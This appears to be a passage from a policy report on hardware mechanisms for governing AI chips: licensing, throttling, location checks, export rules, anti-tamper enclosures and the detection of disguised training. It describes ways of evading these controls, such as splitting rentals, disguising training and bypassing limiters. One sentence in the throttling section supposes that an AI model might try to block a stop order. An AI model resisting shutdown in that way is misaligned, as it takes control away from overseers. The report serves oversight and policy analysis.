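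Like the firmware version, the blocks can only allow or stop computing in general, although Petrie suggests that later versions could tie a licence to a particular model or job. They reveal almost nothing about the user's work, because the chip sends out only a batch of random numbers. Petrie estimates the batch at about 10 kilobytes, which at 16 bytes per number fits a chip with several hundred blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. Operators of data centres that are cut off from the internet may still object, since a corrupted chip could hide stolen data in output that looks random.

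Ansari thinks the main weakness is that the blocks are scattered across the chip with no protective boundary around them. The signing key seems a more serious weakness, because a physical attack unlocks only one chip at a time, whereas a thief with the key could license every chip that accepts its signatures. To prevent tampering, the manufacturer would build the matching public key permanently into the circuits, and so could not replace it in chips already sold. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign.

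### FlexHEG: a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let a chip enforce rules on the work it does. Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to the data and instructions passing in both directions. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put it in the network card, because traffic between servers already flows through the card and another manufacturer can supply a replacement card.

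A guarantee processor could cap the computation used to train a model, require tests at intervals during training, or prevent a finished model from running on unapproved chips. It could also require an operating licence for very large training runs only.

Petrie and Aarne work out the cap on computation more fully than their other rules. Large training runs use thousands of chips that pass partial results to one another, which makes it easy to count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends back a result labelled with the total so far, 3,000 operations. If chip A adds those 3,000 to its own 2,000, it records 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000.

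To avoid this, each guarantee processor keeps a separate entry for every chip and attaches the whole list to everything it sends. When it receives a list, it copies any entries it lacks, and if both lists have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher figure. For a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

A developer could still try to cheat by stopping a run at the cap and feeding the half-trained model into a new run, disguised as outside data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require either an auditor to vouch for outside data or a waiting period before the chips could use it. They calculate that with a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

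The guarantee processor has access to nearly everything the user does, but it can keep the details inside the enclosure and release only a signed conclusion, such as that a model used fewer than a given number of operations. FlexHEG could therefore enforce more detailed rules than any of the other designs while disclosing little. Users would have to trust the guarantee processor, so its designers want it to be open source and open to inspection. Privacy also depends on how precisely the rule can be defined. If a rule requires a model to be "safe" and nobody can define that precisely enough for a processor to check, inspectors may have to read the underlying records.

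How strong the enclosure has to be depends on what the device is for. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to prove what a chip has done, because inspectors can find the signs of interference later. To guarantee what a chip will do, the enclosure has to disable the chip when breached, for instance by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses. The enclosure is the weakest point of the design. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break into the best enclosures available now, and an enclosure for AI chips is harder to design because it must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

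The guarantee processor would also reduce performance somewhat. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take the equivalent of 3% of the chip's computing power, and that encrypting its memory traffic would take 11%. Nobody has measured how much a complete system would reduce performance.

Like simpler licensed chips, a FlexHEG device cannot detect a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues concede that searching a program for security flaws involves the same computation whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. They also acknowledge how much power the device would give to whoever writes its rules. A licence could specify a minimum version of the rules, so that an owner who declined an update would lose the use of the chip. Buyers would be accepting rules that did not exist when they bought the chip,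 so the designers suggest that several states should have to approve each change.

### Performance counters and throttling

A cheaper approach uses counters already in chips. Ansari, drawing on a RAND report, says the H100 keeps totals of operations, instructions, memory accesses, data traffic and power use. With some additional logic, the chip could compare one of these totals with a maximum set by a licence. The licence could then limit operations or traffic between chips, which a count of clock cycles cannot do.

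If the chip compares its usage count with the limit internally, outsiders learn only that it has reached the limit. If the owner has to report the totals, they can reveal much more, because different kinds of work leave different patterns. In cooperative settings, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use, network traffic and processor activity. The counters are vulnerable because firmware can access them and their designers, who built them for debugging, did not plan for owners who wanted to falsify them. Ansari would use the counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and reserve sealed guarantee processors for international agreements.

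In July 2026, a Princeton group's paper, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), proposed circuits that would slow AI work on command, with several levels of severity. AI chips depend on a steady supply of data from small, fast memories near the processing units, and the circuits would make these memories smaller or slower.

A language model first processes the user's whole request and then writes its answer piece by piece, and the two phases use memory differently. In simulations of an A100 chip, cutting the main shared cache to one-eighth of its size reduced the speed of the first phase by 80% and of the second by only 3%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond had almost no effect on the first phase but reduced the speed of the second by 80%. Two further controls, which restrict the flow of data, slowed the first phase by about two-thirds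 and the second by less than a fifth. An operator would need to combine controls to slow both phases substantially.

The controls were fairly selective. They slowed the language model far more than six programs for scientific computing, graphics and format conversion, except for one simulation that depends heavily on the same fast memory. Switching off some of the chip's processing units slowed nearly everything. The slowest control took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles. The paper converts this to 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's speed it is nearer 57 microseconds. Either is fast enough to interrupt a model mid-answer.

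Throttling can only slow AI work, and the circuits report nothing about the user. Whatever decides when to activate them might have to observe a great deal, though, and Ma and Forzani leave that part to others. This trigger is the weakest point of the proposal. Ma and Forzani suggest that it could come from a detector on the chip, which depends on progress in understanding what goes on inside AI models, or from an outside authority. An outside authority would send a stop order, which the owner or the AI model itself may try to block. The chip could instead run slowly until a licence raised its speed, but then a keyholder could throttle it by not issuing one. The proposal also assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, which the thousands of security blocks and the sealed enclosure are meant to ensure.

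### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, covers 20 hardware mechanisms, including most of these designs. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. The taxonomy also rates how close each mechanism is to use. Currently deployable mechanisms have a working prototype or product, while near-term ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and speculative ones exist only as concepts. Where published sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Several mechanisms appear more than once because some versions are further along than others.

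| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; recognising AI work on cooperative systems; power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; licensing rules that rely on reporting |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers; software location checks; chip registries; recognising AI work that users disguise | Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Limits on cluster size through outside networking; broad control of chip production |
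| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip | Attestation of AI jobs; proof of training; FlexHEG claims; attestation that can resist states | Off-switches in the silicon; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Networking limits inside the chip; political acceptance of remote disablement |

The measures in the top row require no change to the chip. They depend on companies keeping accurate records and on officials being able to inspect or act on them. This may be enough for a national regulator, which can punish a cloud company that lies. But a government that has signed a treaty with a rival cannot punish the rival's cloud companies, and neither side will want foreign inspectors reading its researchers' code. Each therefore needs evidence, and perhaps enforcement, from the hardware itself.

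Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are among the least mature. The main examples are counting operations on the chip, off-switches in the silicon and proof of training. For a proof of training, the developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check that each copy led to the next. Researchers have published early versions of such protocols, but none is yet both secure and efficient enough for this purpose.

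These ratings seem to conflict with Petrie's 2024 estimate that firmware licensing could reach existing chips within a year. Much of the difference arises because Petrie and Ansari assume different opponents. Petrie counts on the manufacturer's help and accepts that an expensive physical attack could defeat the firmware, while Ansari's more demanding ratings are for hardware that has to withstand a state that has the chip. Firmware licences might make smuggled chips less useful to an ordinary buyer. Rival states that wanted to verify a treaty soon would have to start with physical inspections, which need no new chips but cannot provide continuous monitoring of a data centre.

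## Checking where chips are and who uses them

A government can roughly check whether an AI chip is still in the country where it was sold by using an accurate clock and the attestation keys already inside commercial chips. This doesn't require an off-switch or a sealed enclosure. Finding out who uses the chip takes different evidence, because a company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

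### Measuring distance by delay

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the method depends on trusted "landmark" servers at known positions. A server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number stops the owner from preparing replies in advance.

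Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives 8 milliseconds after the server sends its challenge, the signal has travelled at most 1,600 km there and back, so the chip is within 800 km. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip uses some of that time to sign its reply. A cautious inspector would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond and would raise the limit to 1,200 km.

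Suppose an exporter has sold the chip to a data centre in Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to reply by fibre, or 13 by radio. A reply within 8 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, which is farther away.

A slow reply doesn't show where a chip is, because the chip could be in China or in the right building behind a congested network. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so interfering with the network can only make a chip look farther away than it is. An inspector can therefore accept a fast reply as proof that the chip is nearby, and treat a slow one as a reason to try again or to visit. A chip that never replies may be missing, but the lack of a reply doesn't show where it went.

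Using more servers narrows the search, because the chip has to be inside the circle around each of them, but CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, a major site for data centres across a narrow strait. Twenty miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, and ordinary network delays can easily exceed that.

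### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill directs the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced AI chips. It also requires manufacturers to report credible information about chips that may have gone to restricted users, and it orders a study of further safeguards against misuse and theft. The original bill gave the department 180 days to impose the location requirement and also required manufacturers to report attempts at tampering.

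Companies could comply through site inspections or sworn statements instead of measuring delays, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Signals from the chip are the hardest of these methods to evade, according to MIT Technology Review, and CSET concluded in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest.

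The version intended for the annual defence bill seems to keep this choice. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that it would require exported chips to have a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". An inventory is much weaker evidence than a signed reply, and it requires no change to the chip. If the Commerce Department accepts inventories, the law may require only paperwork from exporters and no built-in control.

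The Act would not require a kill switch, meaning a way to disable a chip remotely. Infobae reports that officials could locate chips but could not switch off the ones that smugglers had diverted. Unless the final text forbids kill switches, officials could use other powers to demand one later. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify an operating licence before connecting. Location would then be an obvious condition for renewing the licence.

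Congress had not passed the Act by 5 December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just given the last approval needed to include it in the final defence bill, with minimal changes, but congressional leaders had not released the text. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and that the Act had already survived the negotiations in which the White House typically lobbies for final changes. In November the Trump administration discussed the Act with lawmakers but did not endorse it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

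### The evidence of smuggling and the objections to tracking

Supporters of the Act argue that smugglers get around the existing controls on a large scale. Transformer cites a New York Times report of vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and a Financial Times investigation that found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. Grunewald explains that a shell company typically imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

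Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By October 2026 the company was telling MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found only insignificant diversion, tiny compared with the computing capacity China already had. Although charges are not convictions and nobody has a reliable total, Huang's claim that there was no evidence is no longer tenable. Nvidia's claim that the diversion is insignificant is also doubtful if the Financial Times figure of $1 billion in three months is right. That is over 40% of the $2.4 billion that, by Eastland's account, Nvidia earned from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026.

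The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Another objection is that foreign customers will not trust chips that can report on them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to sell in China under US export limits. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in chips and that American experts had claimed Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. The Chip Security Act was still a proposal, but it had already given Chinese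 officials a reason to question American chips.

Nvidia replied on 5 August with a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The company said its chips had none of these and never should, because hackers could use a built-in way to reach or disable a chip as easily as a government could. Cryptographers had made a similar argument in the 1990s against the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the US government.

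This argument is stronger against kill switches than against delay measurement. A chip that signs a random number reveals its identity and rough location, but it gives the server no access to the owner's data and no way to stop the chip. A foreign buyer could also reasonably worry that the maker would later add more functions to the same firmware.

Nvidia's statement distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the customer controls. The location software it announced in December 2025, later named Fleet Intelligence, was optional in this sense. Customers could install it to monitor their chips across several data centres, and Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could identify the country a chip was in. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds"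 (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The requirement comes from a supplier rather than a law, but a neocloud that depends on Nvidia's chips can hardly refuse it.

Nvidia's tracking software estimates location partly from communication delays and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will use it to verify chips' identities and locations during government inspections, and will also make its own physical checks. The company has not disclosed any penalties for customers that fail to comply (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*) or given a start date (Voltgrid News). The software makes it harder for the industry to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate. That does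 not establish how well it would work if an owner tried to deceive it.

### Checking who rents the chips

Location checks don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a permitted country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power. The share rises to a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk describes these model-based numbers as illustrative.

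The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

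Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to restricted companies. These have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Russia, Iran or about 20 other places. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832 units. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that it takes 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, to exceed the threshold.

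This is a small cluster by the standards of leading developers. At 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The limit therefore also covers companies that rent chips only to run finished models for many users.

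A company that sells chips or servers to a data centre must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The data centre therefore has to investigate its customers before it can answer. If it will not or cannot answer, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

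The data centre also has to check who its customers' models are for. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers, for example, a customer in Singapore that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

These duties continue after the sale. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule binds a data-centre operator even if it had no part in importing the chips. An operator that later takes on enough restricted customers to pass the threshold needs a licence, even if the chips have not moved. Operators that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

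BIS also says that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review regards this as a retroactive ban, because many companies had thought such rentals were legal. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

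Customer checks need no new hardware, so a government can introduce them quickly. But they depend on contracts, ownership records and the honesty of whoever fills in the forms. US authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and says it complies with export laws. ChinaTalk treats the case as a warning that computing power can reach Chinese companies through seemingly innocuous intermediaries. To make such intermediaries harder to use, the November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports.

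The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees next. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which operates the two largest data-centre sites in Johor, earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. An outsider could not tell from a contract whether that company's chips were ranking videos or training a chatbot. Someone would have to monitor the computing itself, for example by using classifiers that can recognise workloads from power and traffic patterns on cooperative systems.

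The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access. Congress has not passed that bill, and WilmerHale doubts whether the agency has the power to impose every part of the rule without it. Nvidia has said it will implement the rule and supports legislation to authorise it.

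In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented computing power cut off by enforcing the rule puts China's supply for advanced training a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The estimate covers only chips, and Chinese developers could make up some of the difference by copying American models' methods or outputs.

### Splitting use between providers

The way BIS counts computing power leaves another gap. BIS adds up the computing power that restricted companies receive at one data centre, or across "linked" data centres that operate as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Suppose a company in Beijing wants 3,500 H100s. If it rented them all at one site, the total would be more than 55 million units and the site would need a licence. If it rented 700 from each of five unconnected providers, each would supply about 11.1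 million units. Even if every provider identified its customer correctly, none would need a licence under the new threshold, as long as it had no other restricted customers and the Beijing company used no more than half of that provider's capacity.

Splitting chips across unconnected data centres makes them less useful for large training runs, which need fast links between chips. Five groups of 700 chips would be better suited to running finished models or many small experiments. The company could connect the groups with its own software, which might turn the sites into linked data centres, but a provider might not notice. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how BIS adds sites together.

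To detect a split, someone would have to combine all the providers' records. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports, but neither figure identifies the tenants. BIS could instead require providers to report every restricted customer, however small, and add up the totals for each parent company. A customer using a front company would still escape the count, and the agency would hold a register of how much computing power companies from rival countries rent, from whom and where.

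## Whether built-in controls withstand evasion and attack

Built-in controls can fail because someone evades them, disables them, or captures them and turns them on the people who depend on the system. A company can evade a control without breaking it, for instance by splitting its rentals among five cloud providers so that the control doesn't apply. Protecting against one of these failures can make another worse. For example, owners who cannot remove an off-switch from their chips still cannot remove it after a thief steals the key.

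### Who would try to disable a control

How strong a control has to be depends on who wants to get rid of it. Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers. The lowest is companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They would mostly look for flaws in software and firmware. Manufacturers can in principle stop them with techniques the best AI chips already use, such as signed firmware.

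Criminal groups and other well-funded private actors could also attack the hardware, operating from countries that tolerate them. Some of the equipment they would need is sold openly. The H100's existing protections do little to stop someone with physical access to the chip.

States have specialist laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter it, but the work is slow, and Ansari thinks that doing it to thousands of chips would be uneconomic even for a state. The more serious danger is that a state interferes with the design or the factory, because a single hidden change would then appear in every chip of a production run.

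States and AI developers may try unusually hard to defeat built-in controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that secretly escaping a limit could bring large economic or military advantages. It recommends several layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

Petrie and colleagues want their sealed FlexHEG devices to resist tampering even by states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an estimate of one to five years for developing tamper-proof chips, which stop working permanently when someone breaks them open.

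Ansari argues for a lower standard, tamper-evident hardware combined with inspections. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cannot physically stop a country from misusing its nuclear material but tries to ensure that others find out. Two reasons for accepting this standard are that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available and that inspectors need to find only one altered chip to expose a cheat. Suppose an operator has altered 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre. If tampering always leaves a visible mark, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If the operator has altered only ten, the chance falls to 3%, but ten chips are of little use for training a large model.

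CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) also treats tamper-evidence as the next step, and as enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Chip makers would then work towards tamper-proof designs that reduce the need for visits.

Inspections deter only an adversary that fears exposure. A government that had decided to leave a treaty could expel the inspectors, remove the controls and keep using the chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the chip if someone tries to remove the controls. A faulty sensor could then destroy a working chip, so their design goals include a low rate of false alarms. For now tamper-evidence looks like the more realistic aim because it is easier to engineer, although it requires more diplomacy to negotiate the inspectors' access.

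### Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what customers do with its chips. In February 2021 it was about to launch the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers that was also suited to mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned coins by using their cards to make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the card's driver, the software a computer uses to operate it, would detect mining and slow it by about half. Miners could buy a separate product instead.

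Nvidia said that users could not remove its cryptocurrency mining limiter because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*.

Nvidia caused the first failure. In March 2021 it released a driver for software developers that lacked the complete limiting code, and some cards could mine at full speed again. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that the company then withdrew the driver. Nvidia later put limiters in most of its RTX 3000 cards, but a mining program called NBMiner raised their speed to about 70% of the full rate, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

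In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining-software company, restored full mining speed on most of the cards. Cibean reports in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* that an RTX 3080 Ti went from about 80 million guesses a second to more than 110 million. The bypass did not work on two models with a newer version of the limiter. By then Ethereum's price had halved and Ethereum was about to stop using this kind of mining, so the bypass was worth much less than it would have been a year earlier.

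The limiter lasted a little over a year against Ansari's lowest tier of adversary. NiceHash had to defeat it only once, after which any owner could download the result. The argument that attacks on hardware are too laborious to repeat across thousands of chips does not apply when the flaw is in software.

A simple operating licence might work better than a limiter on cryptocurrency mining, and a mandate could add penalties and inspections, which miners never faced. But a limiter that slows miners during a price boom can serve its purpose in a year, while a control on AI chips would have to hold for as long as the chips are useful.

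### Old chips, foreign chips and new methods

Even a control that nobody can disable has no effect on chips that lack it, including those already sold. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop mechanisms that were secure enough. Ansari, citing the same research, adds about 4 years for them to become widespread. If the firms started in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

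Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range with a different method. They allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for developing the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The estimate for older chips assumes that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slowed, those chips would stay useful for that purpose for longer. They would also remain useful to people who only want to run finished models. New firmware, or parts fitted to existing servers, could arrive sooner but would give weaker protection.

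These delays matter because a mandate works best while a few companies make all the advanced chips. Ansari roughly estimates that this advantage could fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. The controls might become widespread just as buyers gain another source of chips.

An American mandate would not bind a Chinese company that designs and makes chips in China. Ansari cites conflicting assessments of such chips. According to one, China is generations behind in important manufacturing technology, but according to another, its chips are approaching recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic study in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry. A compulsory off-switch could have the same effect, since even a proposal for location checks led Chinese officials to question Nvidia's products.

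Developers may also stop needing large clusters with fast connections. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites combine their changes only occasionally. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the sites combined their changes every 38 minutes, according to Ansari. By April 2026, start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. It was still unclear whether the method could scale to the largest models.

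Spreading out training this way weakens any control that depends on finding or limiting a large cluster. It has much less effect on a licence in each chip, because once the licence expires, the chip stops working wherever the chip is.

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap on computation even if every chip counted its operations perfectly. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today, California's threshold, would take about 10^25 in a little over three years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which advocates tamper-proof caps on computation, concedes that innovation would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. It suggests that experts lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computation than before. But each reduction brings more universities and ordinary businesses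 under the rule, and in time the cap would no longer single out the most powerful developers.

Developers can also evade the existing thresholds. Ansari describes a company that trains a large model, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model that stays under the threshold. A rule that applied only to the model on sale would not cover the large one.

### Recognising disguised training

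To catch a training run spread over several providers, a regulator first has to recognise each part of it as training. Ansari reports that classifiers of AI training are 95% accurate, a figure taken from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulators. The original experiment, described in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), was narrower. It used readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use from 3,430 jobs on an MIT supercomputer, all already known to be deep learning. The classifiers had to identify which type of model each job used, and the best were right at least 95% of the time. The experiment did not test whether a classifier can tell AI from other computing, or training from inference, and nobody in it tried to hide their work.

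*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that real workloads are more varied and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a cloud company ran 10,000 jobs, ten of which were forbidden training runs, a classifier that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch nine or ten of the forbidden runs but also flag about 500 innocent jobs.

Two studies from 2026 tested disguised training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) relied on a physical difference between training and inference. To learn from a text, a model has to process it and then work backwards through its calculations to adjust the weights, which takes about three times as much computation as processing alone. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, using readings the chips already provide. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise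 and retrained their classifier to detect them.

The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall and averaged 92.2% on families of disguise absent from its training data. Its detection rate was lowest, between 43% and 87%, when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. But it caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together, which is more relevant to large models.

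All these results depend on readings that have not been falsified, but the readings pass through software that the chip's operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that monitoring an operator would require tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings.

An inspector could instead bring a separate instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and made five-second recordings. A classifier used these recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to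 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule raised that rate to at least 98%.

The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, depending on the method and the model. At 69%, a cheating developer would need more than three times as many chips or as much time. This suggests that inspectors with their own instruments could make hidden training much less efficient. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip and four disguises, and a determined state would try others. Their method also requires physical access to the machines and probably a permanent presence on site.

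### Mandated access as a shared vulnerability

Security specialists have long objected that a control which lets the authorities into a system will eventually let in others. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mandated access function lets an outsider enter a system or give it orders, whether or not the user agrees.
2. The system identifies the outsider by a credential, such as a key, and will obey anyone else who obtains it.
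3. The law puts the same function in every product, so one stolen key or one design flaw can expose a great many users.
4. Such a valuable target attracts the most capable attackers, and no institution can count on keeping all of them out for years.

If all this is right, a mandate creates a weakness that the products would not otherwise have, and the people who obey the law bear the risk. Past cases provide some evidence about whether institutions can protect the keys and avoid serious flaws.

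The Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993, encrypted telephone calls. Two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. The case shows that the National Security Agency, which designed the chip, could overlook a serious flaw in an access system. It is not evidence of capture, because no theft of the keys came to light. Clipper was voluntary, few people bought the devices, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

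*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and thirteen other security specialists, responded to renewed government efforts to gain access to encrypted data. It argued that guaranteed access would prevent good practices such as deleting keys after use, make systems more complicated and therefore more prone to flaws, and concentrate valuable keys where attackers would look for them. This was expert reasoning about proposals, not a test of a working system. The warnings about complexity and concentrated targets also apply to chip licences, while the one about deleting keys applies mainly to controls that expose what people write or say.

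The breach of American wiretap systems is stronger evidence. A 1994 law requires US telephone companies to build their networks so that investigators with a court order can intercept communications, as Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* explains. In 2024 US authorities disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into some of these companies. The group reached at least nine of them and their systems for handling legal access requests, according to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

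The Record's *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps* quotes an official statement that the hackers stole customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests. A foreign intelligence service could use the copied information to learn whom American investigators were watching.

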